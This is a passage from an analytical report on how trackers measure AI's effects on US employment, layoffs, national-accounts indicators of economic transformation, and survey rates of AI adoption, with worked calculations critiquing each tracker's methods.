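The Budget Lab's latest analysis, from October 14, 2026, similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

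This doesn't contradict the Canaries Dashboard, because Stanford's own data would look stable by Yale's method. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. If that quintile started with 38.3% of workers, it ended with about

38.3% × 1.04 ÷ 1.06 = 37.6%.

The measure can look stable, changing by 0.7 points in three and a half years, even though the same records contain the 19% shortfall among young workers. The Yale researchers acknowledge this limit, writing that their method would detect a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. They also write that their results are consistent with evidence that AI is hurting early-career workers.

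### Adjusting for other differences between occupations

Steady totals could also hide an effect of AI if something else was pushing exposed occupations in the opposite direction. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that occupations differ in exposure to tariffs, reliance on immigrant workers, pandemic over-hiring and remote work.

Suppose employment grows by 2% in exposed office jobs. Among less exposed jobs, it falls by 5% in factories hit by tariffs and grows by 5% everywhere else. If the two less exposed groups are equally large, their average growth is zero, so the exposed jobs seem to be growing 2 percentage points faster. But they are growing 3 points slower than the less exposed jobs that tariffs didn't affect.

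Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn address this problem in a follow-up for the Budget Lab that adjusts for differences between exposed and other occupations. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* summarizes a Budget Lab analysis, apparently the same one, that found no evidence that large language models are affecting employment or wages in the United States. According to the summary, the result is only as strong as the researchers' ability to separate the arrival of these tools from other shocks.

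That is hard when the differences overlap, as exposure to AI and to remote work do. The adjusted estimate then has a wide margin of error, so a finding of "no evidence" can be compatible with a moderate effect. The follow-up is a good reason to doubt that AI has greatly changed national employment, but a weaker reason to doubt a decline among 22- to 25-year-olds, who are a small part of the workforce.

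### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has published its Economic Index every few months since early 2025. It tracks how people use Claude, not job gains or losses.

A companion study, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), connects this usage to jobs. It finds that workers in the most exposed professions are more likely to be older, female, better educated and higher paid. This is compatible with the Canaries pattern, in which the youngest workers do worst. Anthropic compares people in exposed professions with people in other professions, while Stanford compares young and older people within the exposed group. A profession can have an older workforce than average and still be hiring fewer beginners, which would itself make the workforce older.

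The trackers are not fully independent of one another. Stanford takes its automation and augmentation ratios from Anthropic's data, which the Yale team also uses to measure AI use. Gimbel also commented on a draft of Anthropic's study. If Claude's users differ from other AI users, the resulting error will affect all three trackers.

The Yale team found little correlation between how exposed jobs are and how much people use Claude for them. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that nearly all use falls on exposed tasks, because people use Claude mainly for a few exposed tasks, above all coding, and don't use it for many others. Brookings argues that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others should release comparable data.

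### Unemployment claims in California

The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), uses claims for unemployment insurance, the benefit that many people can collect after losing a job. The California Policy Lab launched it in June 2026 with the state agency that handles the claims.

Equitable Growth reports that claims have increased among workers highly exposed to AI who are also highly educated, work in San Francisco, or work in the technology sector. The tracker's creators warn that other economic influences could explain the pattern. A slump in the technology sector is an obvious candidate, since it would affect the same people in the same places.

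The tracker is useful because it measures job loss directly, which payroll records can't do. It mostly misses graduates who never get hired, but it could give an early warning if employers began to dismiss experienced staff.

### Job postings

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, publishes the monthly *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), which includes job postings. In the September 2026 edition, postings for the most exposed occupations trailed those for the least exposed by 29%, compared with 40% in July. The share of workers with at least one AI skill was 7.2%, almost the same as in July. The number of firms adopting AI for the first time each month had fallen by 17%.

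The postings gap narrowed considerably for a two-month period. If postings in the least exposed occupations are set at 100 in both months, those in the most exposed rose from 60 to 71, a relative gain of 18%. AI didn't become less capable over the summer, so hiring budgets or seasonal patterns more likely explain the change. It will probably take several more months of data to tell whether either figure reflects a trend.

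Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were "ghost jobs", positions that the employer never intended to fill. The companies that compile postings rarely let outsiders check how they collect and clean the data.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its figures get a lot of press attention because they come out within days and include cuts that employers attribute to AI.

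Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That is 28% of the total and more than 16 times October's AI figure. In November 2025, employers attributed 6,280 cuts to AI (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

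For the first eleven months of 2026, the AI figure is 142,393, up 160% from a year earlier. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because total cuts fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510. Government cuts fell 92%, which accounts for more than half of that drop. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have risen to about 12%.

A few announcements can dominate a month's total. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Challenger probably counted most of these cuts under AI. If so, one company's plan accounts for much of the November jump, although many of the jobs will exist for years.

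"AI" is also a loose category here. CFi.CN attributes the Procter & Gamble cuts to automation, which in factories and warehouses may mean machinery rather than language models. Many of these jobs would be in the less exposed quintiles of the Canaries Dashboard. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that what had changed was "who is citing it", meaning that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

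Employers also have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, since "we are becoming more efficient with AI" sounds better to investors than "our sales are weak." Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger and the postings company Lightcast say a layoff plan must name the work AI changes. Naming that work would make employers' claims easier to check.

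### The trackers side by side

The Canaries Dashboard offers the most detail on young workers in particular occupations, but the Yale tracker is more representative of the country. Foundations and donors fund Stanford's work, while Anthropic, Revelio Labs and Challenger are businesses that may benefit from interest in their figures.

| Tracker | Run by | Data source | Delay | Age and occupation detail | Whom it represents | What outsiders can obtain | Latest finding |
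|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | Stanford and ADP Research | Payroll records | About three weeks | Both, in more than 730 occupations | Workers at established ADP clients | Results by occupation | Relative shortfall of 19% at ages 22 to 25, June 2026 |
| Yale tracker | Budget Lab at Yale | CPS | About a month for the first report | Both, but few young workers in any one occupation | US households | The underlying public survey records | No link between AI use and employment or unemployment, October 2026 |
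| Anthropic Economic Index | Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | One to two months, in editions every few months | Occupations through their tasks, no age | Claude users | Usage data by task | Coding was 35% of use, February 2026 |
| California AI-Unemployment Tracker | California Policy Lab and the state | Unemployment insurance claims | Short, since people file claims every week | Exposure by education, industry and place | Californians who claim benefits | Published charts, not individual claims | More claims from some highly exposed groups |
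| AI Labor Market Tracker | Revelio Labs | Workforce data, including job postings | Monthly editions | Occupations, no age in the headline figures | Jobs and workers in the company's data | Monthly summary figures | Postings gap of 29%, September 2026 |
| Challenger Report | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Employers' announcements | A few days | Neither, but industry and state | Employers that announce cuts | Monthly totals | 20,992 cuts attributed to AI, November 2026 |

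Most of these trackers sort jobs by exposure scores, so a bad score can distort the results of several trackers at once. Equitable Growth cites a working paper by Yin, Vu and Persico, who found that scores produced with the help of language models vary substantially depending on which model is used. Each tracker could check for this problem by publishing its main result under several sets of scores.

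### More AI layoffs, but no sign of them in unemployment

In the autumn of 2026, Challenger's count of AI layoffs was up 160% on the year, while the Yale team found no link between AI and unemployment. A rough calculation shows that both results could be right even if every employer is telling the truth about why it cut jobs.

ADP's share of the national payroll implies that the country has roughly 156 million workers, so the 142,393 cuts equal about 0.09% of them. Even if all those people were unemployed at the same time, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone can move the monthly CPS estimate of that rate by about 0.2 points.

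The effect would be easier to see if all the cuts fell on the most exposed fifth of workers, around 31 million people. Unemployment in that group would then rise by almost half a point. But people don't all lose their jobs in the same month. If the cuts were spread evenly over the eleven months and each person took three months to find work, about

142,393 ÷ 11 × 3 = 39,000

people would be unemployed at any one time. That would raise the group's unemployment rate by 0.12 points. Even with a full year of CPS data, the change would have to be around 0.3 points to stand out from chance.

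The real effect is probably smaller still, since some of the announced cuts won't happen until 2030. Challenger tracks employers' plans and the reasons they give, while the CPS measures how many people are out of work after all hiring, firing and resigning, regardless of the reason. Employers' hiring plans were also up 36% in 2026, which could offset some of the cuts.

Neither source would clearly show a drop in entry-level hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

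### What federal statistics collect and lack

The federal government already collects most of the information researchers need, but rarely in one place. Beech reviews the main sources and concludes that they can't yet establish whether AI is changing the labor market.

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey reports hires, openings and departures every month, which is useful for studying entry-level hiring. But it breaks them down by industry and region rather than occupation, and it samples only about 16,000 workplaces. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey covers occupations in detail but comes out only once a year. The WARN Act requires large employers to give notice before mass layoffs, but the notices go to state and local governments rather than a federal database, and they leave out remote workers.

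Coverage of independent contractors is another gap. A company that stops buying illustrations from freelancers cuts nobody from its payroll, and the freelancers usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Tax records show what contractors earn, but researchers may have to wait a year or more for them. The Canaries Dashboard has the same gap, which could matter a lot in fields such as translation and writing, where much of the work is freelance.

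Federal surveys ask firms about AI, but often only whether they use it, so a company where one manager uses a chatbot can count the same as one that has rebuilt its call center around AI. The answers also aren't linked to data on what happens to those firms' workers.

The most promising source is the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, which links workers to employers through the wage records that employers file with the states. It follows people from job to job and through periods without work, with a delay of four to six months. It doesn't record their occupations, but a growing number of states now ask employers for job titles and hours. If every state did this, researchers could repeat Stanford's analysis for nearly all employees and see whether young people missing from one firm had found work at another. The results would arrive months after ADP's but would settle much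 of the argument about whether ADP's clients are typical.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also begun to classify jobs by AI exposure. Its categories are on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, dated August 27, 2026. Official categories would make studies easier to compare.

### Proposals for official reporting

Congress calls on the BLS to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", in a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). In the spring, nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, followed up with a letter urging the BLS, the Department of Labor and the Census Bureau to improve their data.

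Several bills would go further:

- **S. 4742**, the U.S. Senate's *To authorize certain labor market data collection activities* (2026), would improve federal measurement of AI's effects on the workforce. Senators Kelly, Banks and Young introduced it on June 10, the day the Stanford dashboards went online, and the Senate sent it to committee.
- **H.R. 9381**, the AWARE Act, would require the BLS to compile statistics on AI adoption. A House committee has advanced it, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.
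- **S. 4476**, another bill in the U.S. Congress, would set up a framework for AI companies to share usage data relevant to jobs, in a form that doesn't identify anyone. Companies could take part voluntarily.

Warner and Hawley have also proposed that employers report AI-related layoffs to the government. This would cover firms that don't announce layoffs publicly, but as with Challenger's count, employers would decide which cuts to blame on AI. The reports would also miss jobs that employers never fill. Researchers would probably learn more if job titles were added to wage records, since nobody would have to guess why employers made cuts.

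In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the Department of Labor to create an AI Workforce Research Hub. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, written before the Hub opened, sets out ways for it to collect data and publish frequent analyses. The bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its current term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

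## National accounts: the Transformation Tracker

An AI boom large enough to transform the economy should show up in much more than entry-level hiring. The Transformation Tracker is meant to detect such a boom using data on the whole American economy. Much of this data comes from the national accounts, the official statistics on what a country produces, earns and invests.

The idea goes back to William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether information technology and AI would push the economy past a point after which growth keeps accelerating. He concluded that this "economic singularity" was not near.

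### Six tests, of which the lab uses three

Nordhaus proposed six signs to look for. The table gives the results from an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017), which used data ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | In the tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Ambiguous | No |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Yes |
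| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Yes |
| Standard statistics miss a growing part of productivity | Negative | No, but planned |

The draft defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. For the two positive results, Nordhaus extended the trends and found that the economy would need about a century or more to reach that rate.

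The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* page explains why the lab left out the other three. Timely estimates of how easily capital can replace labor are hard to produce and interpret. Nordhaus had the same trouble, since the estimates were too imprecise to show which side of the critical value the economy was on.

The lab leaves out the capital-to-output ratio because automation could push it either way. Companies may build data centers years before the centers add much to output, which would raise the ratio. But once machines drive growth, each unit of capital would produce more and more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's equations support this objection, because in the extreme case where output depends on capital alone, output per machine keeps rising as machines improve. Nordhaus expected a rising ratio partly because his test adjusts capital for quality,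 so a computer that is twice as good counts as twice as much capital.

The lab plans to use GDP-B, its measure of consumer benefits, to capture gains that standard statistics miss. Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, but that is only about 0.2% of GDP, so including it wouldn't make growth look explosive. Nordhaus looked for hidden gains in the industries that use computers. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, productivity in those industries should appear to grow unusually fast, but it didn't. The lab could repeat this test with public data while it develops its own.

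### Why growth could speed up

Nordhaus's argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how strongly firms switch between them when their relative price changes. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more machines per worker. Spending on machines relative to wages is then multiplied by 0.90 × 1.125 ≈ 1.01, so capital's share of income rises slightly. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only about 5% more machines per worker. Relative spending is then multiplied by 0.90 × 1.05 ≈ 0.95, so capital's share falls.

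Capital's share matters because of how growth adds up:

growth of output = α × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Economists usually estimate it from capital's share of income. If the labor force is constant and quality-adjusted capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% a year when α is 0.4 and by 8% when α is 0.8.

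With an elasticity above 1, α moves toward 1 as machines get better and cheaper. Firms also invest part of the extra output in more machines, so capital grows faster. Growth therefore accelerates instead of settling at a steady rate. With an elasticity below 1, α shrinks, workers become the bottleneck, and even very fast progress in computing eventually makes little difference.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labor, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow faster and faster, even though labor's share of income shrinks almost to nothing, because total income grows so quickly. However, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and lower labor's share, while wages could rise or fall.

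Economists disagree widely about how fast this could happen. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what American industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in size in about a year. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate very slowly because of "weak links", the tasks that still need people and hold back everything else. If they are right, the tracker could show little for decades, even as machines take over most tasks.

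### The twelve indicators and their grades

The lab grades each indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of transformation. It sorts the indicators by grade rather than combining them into a single score.

| Indicator | Grade at launch, June 2026 | Grade on July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
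| Growth of labor productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share | Strong | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
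| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) also accounts for capital, so its growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. If a warehouse buys robots and ships more boxes with the same staff, its labor productivity rises. Its TFP rises only if the extra output is more than that much added capital would normally produce.

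At launch, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. By July 1, the lab had moved real interest rates from neutral to mild, leaving six neutral, four mild and two strong. No indicator has a contradictory grade in either version.

The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. The lab measures it with the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with prices. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. More productive machines would also make firms willing to pay higher rates to borrow for investment.

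The lab's note on interest rates did not change with the grade. It still describes rates as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution," so readers can't tell from it whether rates jumped or barely crossed a cut-off. Large government deficits can also raise real rates. Expectations of an AI boom may affect rates less than the lab's theory suggests. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which people save heavily because they are unsure whether a boom will come, and rates rise only moderately.

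Most of the indicators graded above neutral cover firms' investment in software, R&D and equipment (three indicators) or electricity (one). All three measures of output and productivity are graded neutral. Federal Reserve staff (2026) distinguish growth led by AI investment from broader transformative effects, and the grades look more like investment-led growth.

### Capital's share along a supply chain

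The network-adjusted capital share, the least familiar indicator, measures how much of a good's price goes to owners of capital across all the firms in its supply chain, not only the last one. The table divides the price of a hypothetical $1,000 laptop.

| Stage | Paid to workers | Paid to owners of capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the laptop | $60 | $240 | 80% |
| Making chips and other parts | $250 | $250 | 50% |
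| Mining and refining materials | $150 | $50 | 25% |
| Whole chain | $460 | $540 | 54% |

Machines do most of the work at the assembly plant, but a smaller share of it across the whole chain. If the plant replaced all its workers with robots, capital's share at that stage would be 100%, but across the chain it would rise only to 60%. The true figure would be lower still, because people also helped to build the robots.

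A network-adjusted share of 100% would mean that machines could make a product, and the machines needed to make it, without human labor, which the lab calls a full self-replication loop. Nothing is close to that yet. Phil Trammell, who works on the tracker and heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the share for American computers and electronics is about 50% and very stable. The lab finds that share flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any sector is also flat, and below its peak earlier in the century.

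These two neutral grades probably deserve more weight than the strong grade for the ordinary capital share. The lab's page says that explosive growth will "naturally drive" capital's share of all income to 100%, but Trammell told Patel that the effect of full automation on the overall share is ambiguous. Automated goods could become so plentiful that people spend most of their money on things they want other people to provide, such as live performances. Labor's share of income could then stay high. Trammell thinks it more likely that people will keep finding new automated products to buy, which would push capital's share up.

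### How the lab assigns a grade

The lab uses each indicator's behavior before 2020 to estimate what values to expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, then compares recent values with that estimate. An invented capital share shows how this works.

1. **Transform the data.** A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the lab replaces it with its logit, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), which can take any value. A share of 35% becomes ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65), or −0.62. Growth rates don't need this step.

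2. **Fit a trend.** The lab fits a straight line to data up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997:

   x_t = a + b × t + u_t

   u_t = φ₁u_{t−1} + … + φ_p u_{t−p} + e_t

Here x is the indicator, t is time, a and b set the line's height and slope, and u is the distance from the line. The second equation allows for autocorrelation, meaning that a value above the line tends to follow another value above it. The number of earlier periods that matter is p, and e is a new random shock. In the example, the line passes through −0.62 in 2010 and rises by 0.01 a year, or about 0.23 percentage points of income.

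3. **Allow for errors in the trend.** A computer uses the fitted equations to generate an artificial history, then fits a new line to it. The lab repeats this many times, a method called a bootstrap. The new lines differ somewhat from one another, which shows how uncertain the original line is.

4. **Simulate the years after 2019.** For each artificial history, the computer generates later values that fluctuate around the new line's height in 2010. It doesn't extend the slope beyond that year.

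5. **Compare.** The lab takes one-year averages of both the real data and the simulated values. If the real average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones, the grade is strong. From the 80th percentile up to the 95th it is mild, and at or below the 20th it is contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

Suppose the simulated averages for 2026 follow a bell curve centered on −0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The middle column below shows the resulting cut-offs, converted back to shares. The last column shows the cut-offs if the simulations instead followed the upward trend to 2026, with the same standard deviation.

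| Grade | Capital share in 2026, baseline held at 2010 | Capital share in 2026, baseline follows the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 33.6% or less | 37.3% or less |
| Neutral | Between 33.6% and 36.3% | Between 37.3% and 40.1% |
| Mild | 36.3% to just under 37.6% | 40.1% to just under 41.5% |
| Strong | 37.6% or more | 41.5% or more |

If the invented share keeps to its old path, it reaches 38.7% in 2026. The lab's method would grade this as strong, even though the trend is the same as before 2019. With the other baseline, the share would be exactly in the middle of the neutral range. The lab's method would also have graded the share as strong by early 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

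### Old trends as new evidence

The lab gives two reasons for choosing the flat baseline. It wants an indicator that was falling before 2019 to recover to a higher level before it counts as evidence, and it wants the persistence of a trend to count too. An indicator that rose between 2010 and 2019 and merely kept those gains can also get a good grade.

This makes the method stricter for some indicators. Information processing equipment fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015 and then recovered. The recovery would look more dramatic if it were measured against a continued decline. The lab gives it only a mild grade, which seems reasonable, because the share has just returned to levels last seen in the early 2000s, when they didn't lead to explosive growth.

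Counting persistence also makes sense if the transformation is a long process that began with ordinary computers. On that view, capital's share should rise steadily for decades before growth takes off. But a strong grade is then evidence that an old trend has continued, and most readers of an AI dashboard will want to know whether AI has changed the trend.

The two strong grades, for the capital share and for software and R&D, illustrate the problem. Nordhaus found positive results in the same two areas with data from before 2016. He found that capital's share had risen by close to half a percentage point a year since 2000, and that intellectual property's share of capital was growing especially strongly. The lab notes that both indicators continue their "historical upward trend without signs of abatement". Generative AI may be helping to sustain these trends, but the grades can't show whether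 it is.

Another measure also suggests that capital's share has risen. According to Haver Analytics, labor's share of income in private businesses outside farming fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. Haver's figures through early 2026 don't yet show the further fall that many people expect AI to cause. The earlier decline is also disputed. In the interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, cited a paper by Atkinson that finds no fall in labor's share when the accounting rules are held constant. Nordhaus also treated the rise in capital's share as an upper bound, because some analysts attribute much of it to housing or measurement error.

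The lab could solve most of this by giving each indicator two grades, one against the 2010 level and one against the continued trend. The choice of 2010 also needs an explanation, because the lab's reasons support a flat baseline but not that particular year. The earlier the baseline year, the easier it is for rising indicators to get good grades. At least the lab uses the fitted line's value in 2010 rather than the actual value, so the aftermath of the financial crisis in that one year doesn't determine the result.

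### How many good grades chance would produce

Some indicators would get good grades even if nothing unusual were happening. By construction, 5% of simulated values are in the strong range and 15% in the mild range. With 12 indicators, chance alone would therefore produce this many of each grade on average:

| Grade | Expected by chance | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
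| Neutral | 7.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

Two strong grades are not very surprising. If the indicators were independent, at least two would be strong about 12% of the time. July's total of six grades of mild or better would occur only about 2% of the time.

But the indicators aren't independent. Electricity is part of the energy system, software is in two of the indicators, and output growth is used to calculate both measures of productivity. Correlation makes good grades more likely to occur together, though it doesn't change their average number. The chance of six or more is therefore probably higher than 2%. The lab could calculate it by simulating all 12 indicators together, with their past correlations, instead of one at a time.

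Even so, continued trends probably explain the good grades better than luck or a sudden effect of AI. The calculation assumes that the indicators would otherwise have stayed around their 2010 levels, but some of them were already rising.

The cut-offs may also be too narrow because the lab estimates normal fluctuations from data that end in 2019. If the economy has become more volatile since the pandemic, ordinary movements will cross the cut-offs more often, in both directions.

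### Productivity and what the accounts miss

In February 2026, four months before the launch, Brynjolfsson's *Financial Times* article "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible" cited the latest official jobs report as evidence of AI's effect on productivity (Fortune, 2026). Torsten Slok took the opposite view, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

The lab's own tracker is closer to Slok's view. It shows no break from recent levels in the growth of labor productivity or TFP. Brynjolfsson could still be right, because a one-year average reacts slowly and productivity could improve noticeably without reaching the 80th percentile. But Carollo and colleagues report that Federal Reserve staff also conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

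Official statistics may also understate growth. An August 2026 report co-written by Trammell, presented on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, estimates that US GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points above the official figures, which leave out most of the income that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, generates in the United States. The accounting is complicated because Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies manufacture them. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

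A correction of 0.3 points is tiny compared with explosive growth, but it could change a grade near a cut-off. It would raise measured output and, because hours worked would stay the same, labor productivity too. With a gap of 2 points, the tracker could miss a large part of the boom it is meant to detect.

A strong grade means only that a value is unusual by past standards, so the change can be small. In the invented example, capital's share needs to be just 2.6 points above its 2010 level to earn one. By comparison, in the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030 and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so capital's share rises by 15 points. The paper's modest scenario adds less than half a point to annual growth, which the tracker might easily miss.

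### From takeoff to transformation

The tracker's definition broadened when its name changed, but its tests stayed the same. At launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* page defined takeoff as explosive economic growth driven by AI, with production shifting mainly to capital. The current version describes a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, in far less time. It gives growth that no longer depends on labor as a key example of the several ways this could happen.

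The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed the research note much less, keeping the old definition under the new name. The tracker's page also still describes the 12 indicators as pointing toward explosive growth. An AI transformation that changed most people's work without causing explosive growth would seem to meet the page's new definition, but many of the indicators might not detect it.

The new name avoids one confusion. Brynjolfsson's article used "take-off" to mean a visible improvement in productivity, while the tracker used "takeoff" to mean growth far beyond anything in modern history. A reader could easily have thought that he and his lab disagreed.

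The rewritten page dropped two warnings. The launch version said a shift from labor to capital would strain political and economic systems, because most people get their income from work. It also said the indicators were consistent with explosive growth but "not necessarily proof" that it was coming. The lab should restore the second warning, since readers can easily take "strong" beside an indicator to mean more than the method supports.

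The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported "no decisive evidence" of a takeoff or transformation at launch, in July and on its latest overview page. This is a fair reading of the grades, but it is a judgment, because the lab has not published a rule for how many strong grades would be decisive or which indicators matter most. Setting such a rule now would make a later announcement of decisive evidence more convincing.

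The lab describes the tracker as monthly, but the latest grades for individual indicators are from July 1, 2026. Monthly updates would change only some of the grades, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its detailed capital stock figures once a year. The three indicators for equipment, software and R&D can therefore stay the same for months, regardless of what AI companies are building.

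The lab has also promised a working paper on the method, which its page still lists as forthcoming. Outsiders can already reproduce the general approach, but some details are missing. For example, the page doesn't give the number of lags chosen for each indicator or explain how a one-year average works for annual data. These details could determine the grade of an indicator close to a cut-off, as real interest rates may have been when the lab regraded them.

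## Surveys of AI use: the Adoption Monitor

The Adoption Monitor uses other researchers' surveys to show who actually uses AI, which payroll records and national accounts don't show. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* currently draws on four surveys of individuals and one of firms. The latest update, from November 18, 2026, combines answers that firms gave last summer with a poll published in June 2025, so readers need to check dates before comparing figures.

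### The five surveys

The main source on individuals is the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming used it in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and found that nearly 40% of this age group used generative AI in late 2024. The team's later column for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, gives 45% for August 2024, so they have probably revised the series. The dashboard's figure for May 2026, including use at work and at home, is 62%, up 17 percentage points in 21 months from the 45% estimate.

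In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people from a panel run by the survey company Dynata, in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They briefly defined generative AI, naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and then asked, "Do you use generative AI for your job?" They took several questions word for word from Bick, Blandin and Deming.

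Gallup asks employees how often they use artificial intelligence in their role, and its broadest measure includes people who use it only a few times a year. The Pew Research Center's poll, by Sidoti and McClain, is the narrowest because it asks only about ChatGPT. It found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023.

For firms, the lab relies on *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives belong to existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. They chose the technologies their business currently uses from a list that included text generation, machine learning and robots. The newest data on the dashboard are from May to July 2026 and add Canada,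 Mexico and South Africa.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 62%, May 2026; use for work alone is nearing 50% |
| Gallup | US employees | AI in one's role, even a few times a year | Nearing 50%, April 2026 |
| Hartley and colleagues | US workers aged 18 and over | Generative AI for one's job, with no time limit | Mid-to-high 30s, end of 2025 |
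| Pew | US adults | ChatGPT, ever | 34%, published June 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives | Any listed AI technology in the business | 69% on average, winter 2025–26 |

### Is use at work still rising?

The surveys appear to differ on whether AI use at work is still growing. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hartley and colleagues report a decrease, while Gallup reports continued increases toward 50%, as do Bick, Blandin and Deming.

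The disagreement has shrunk since the lab first described it. The dashboard cites the January 2026 version of Hartley and colleagues' paper. In the July 2026 version, they say that use at work rose sharply in early 2025 and then leveled off, and they mention a "late-2025 decline" only in a footnote.

A 2025 version of the paper put AI use at work at 43.2% in spring 2025, while the July 2026 version puts it at about 30% at the end of March 2025. The July version puts the rate at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30s, which is a rise from the new spring figure but a clear fall from the old one. A change in how the researchers weight the answers may explain the revision to the spring estimate, which is larger than the current gap between the surveys.

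That gap is fairly small. The Real-Time Population Survey put use at work at 41% in November 2025, according to State of AI, an unsigned online summary of Federal Reserve research. Several differences between the surveys could account for a few points:

- **Age.** Hartley and colleagues include workers over 64, and Bick, Blandin and Deming don't. If 7% of workers were over 64 and none of them used AI, including them would lower a rate of 41% to 38%. This can explain a lower level, but not a fall over time.
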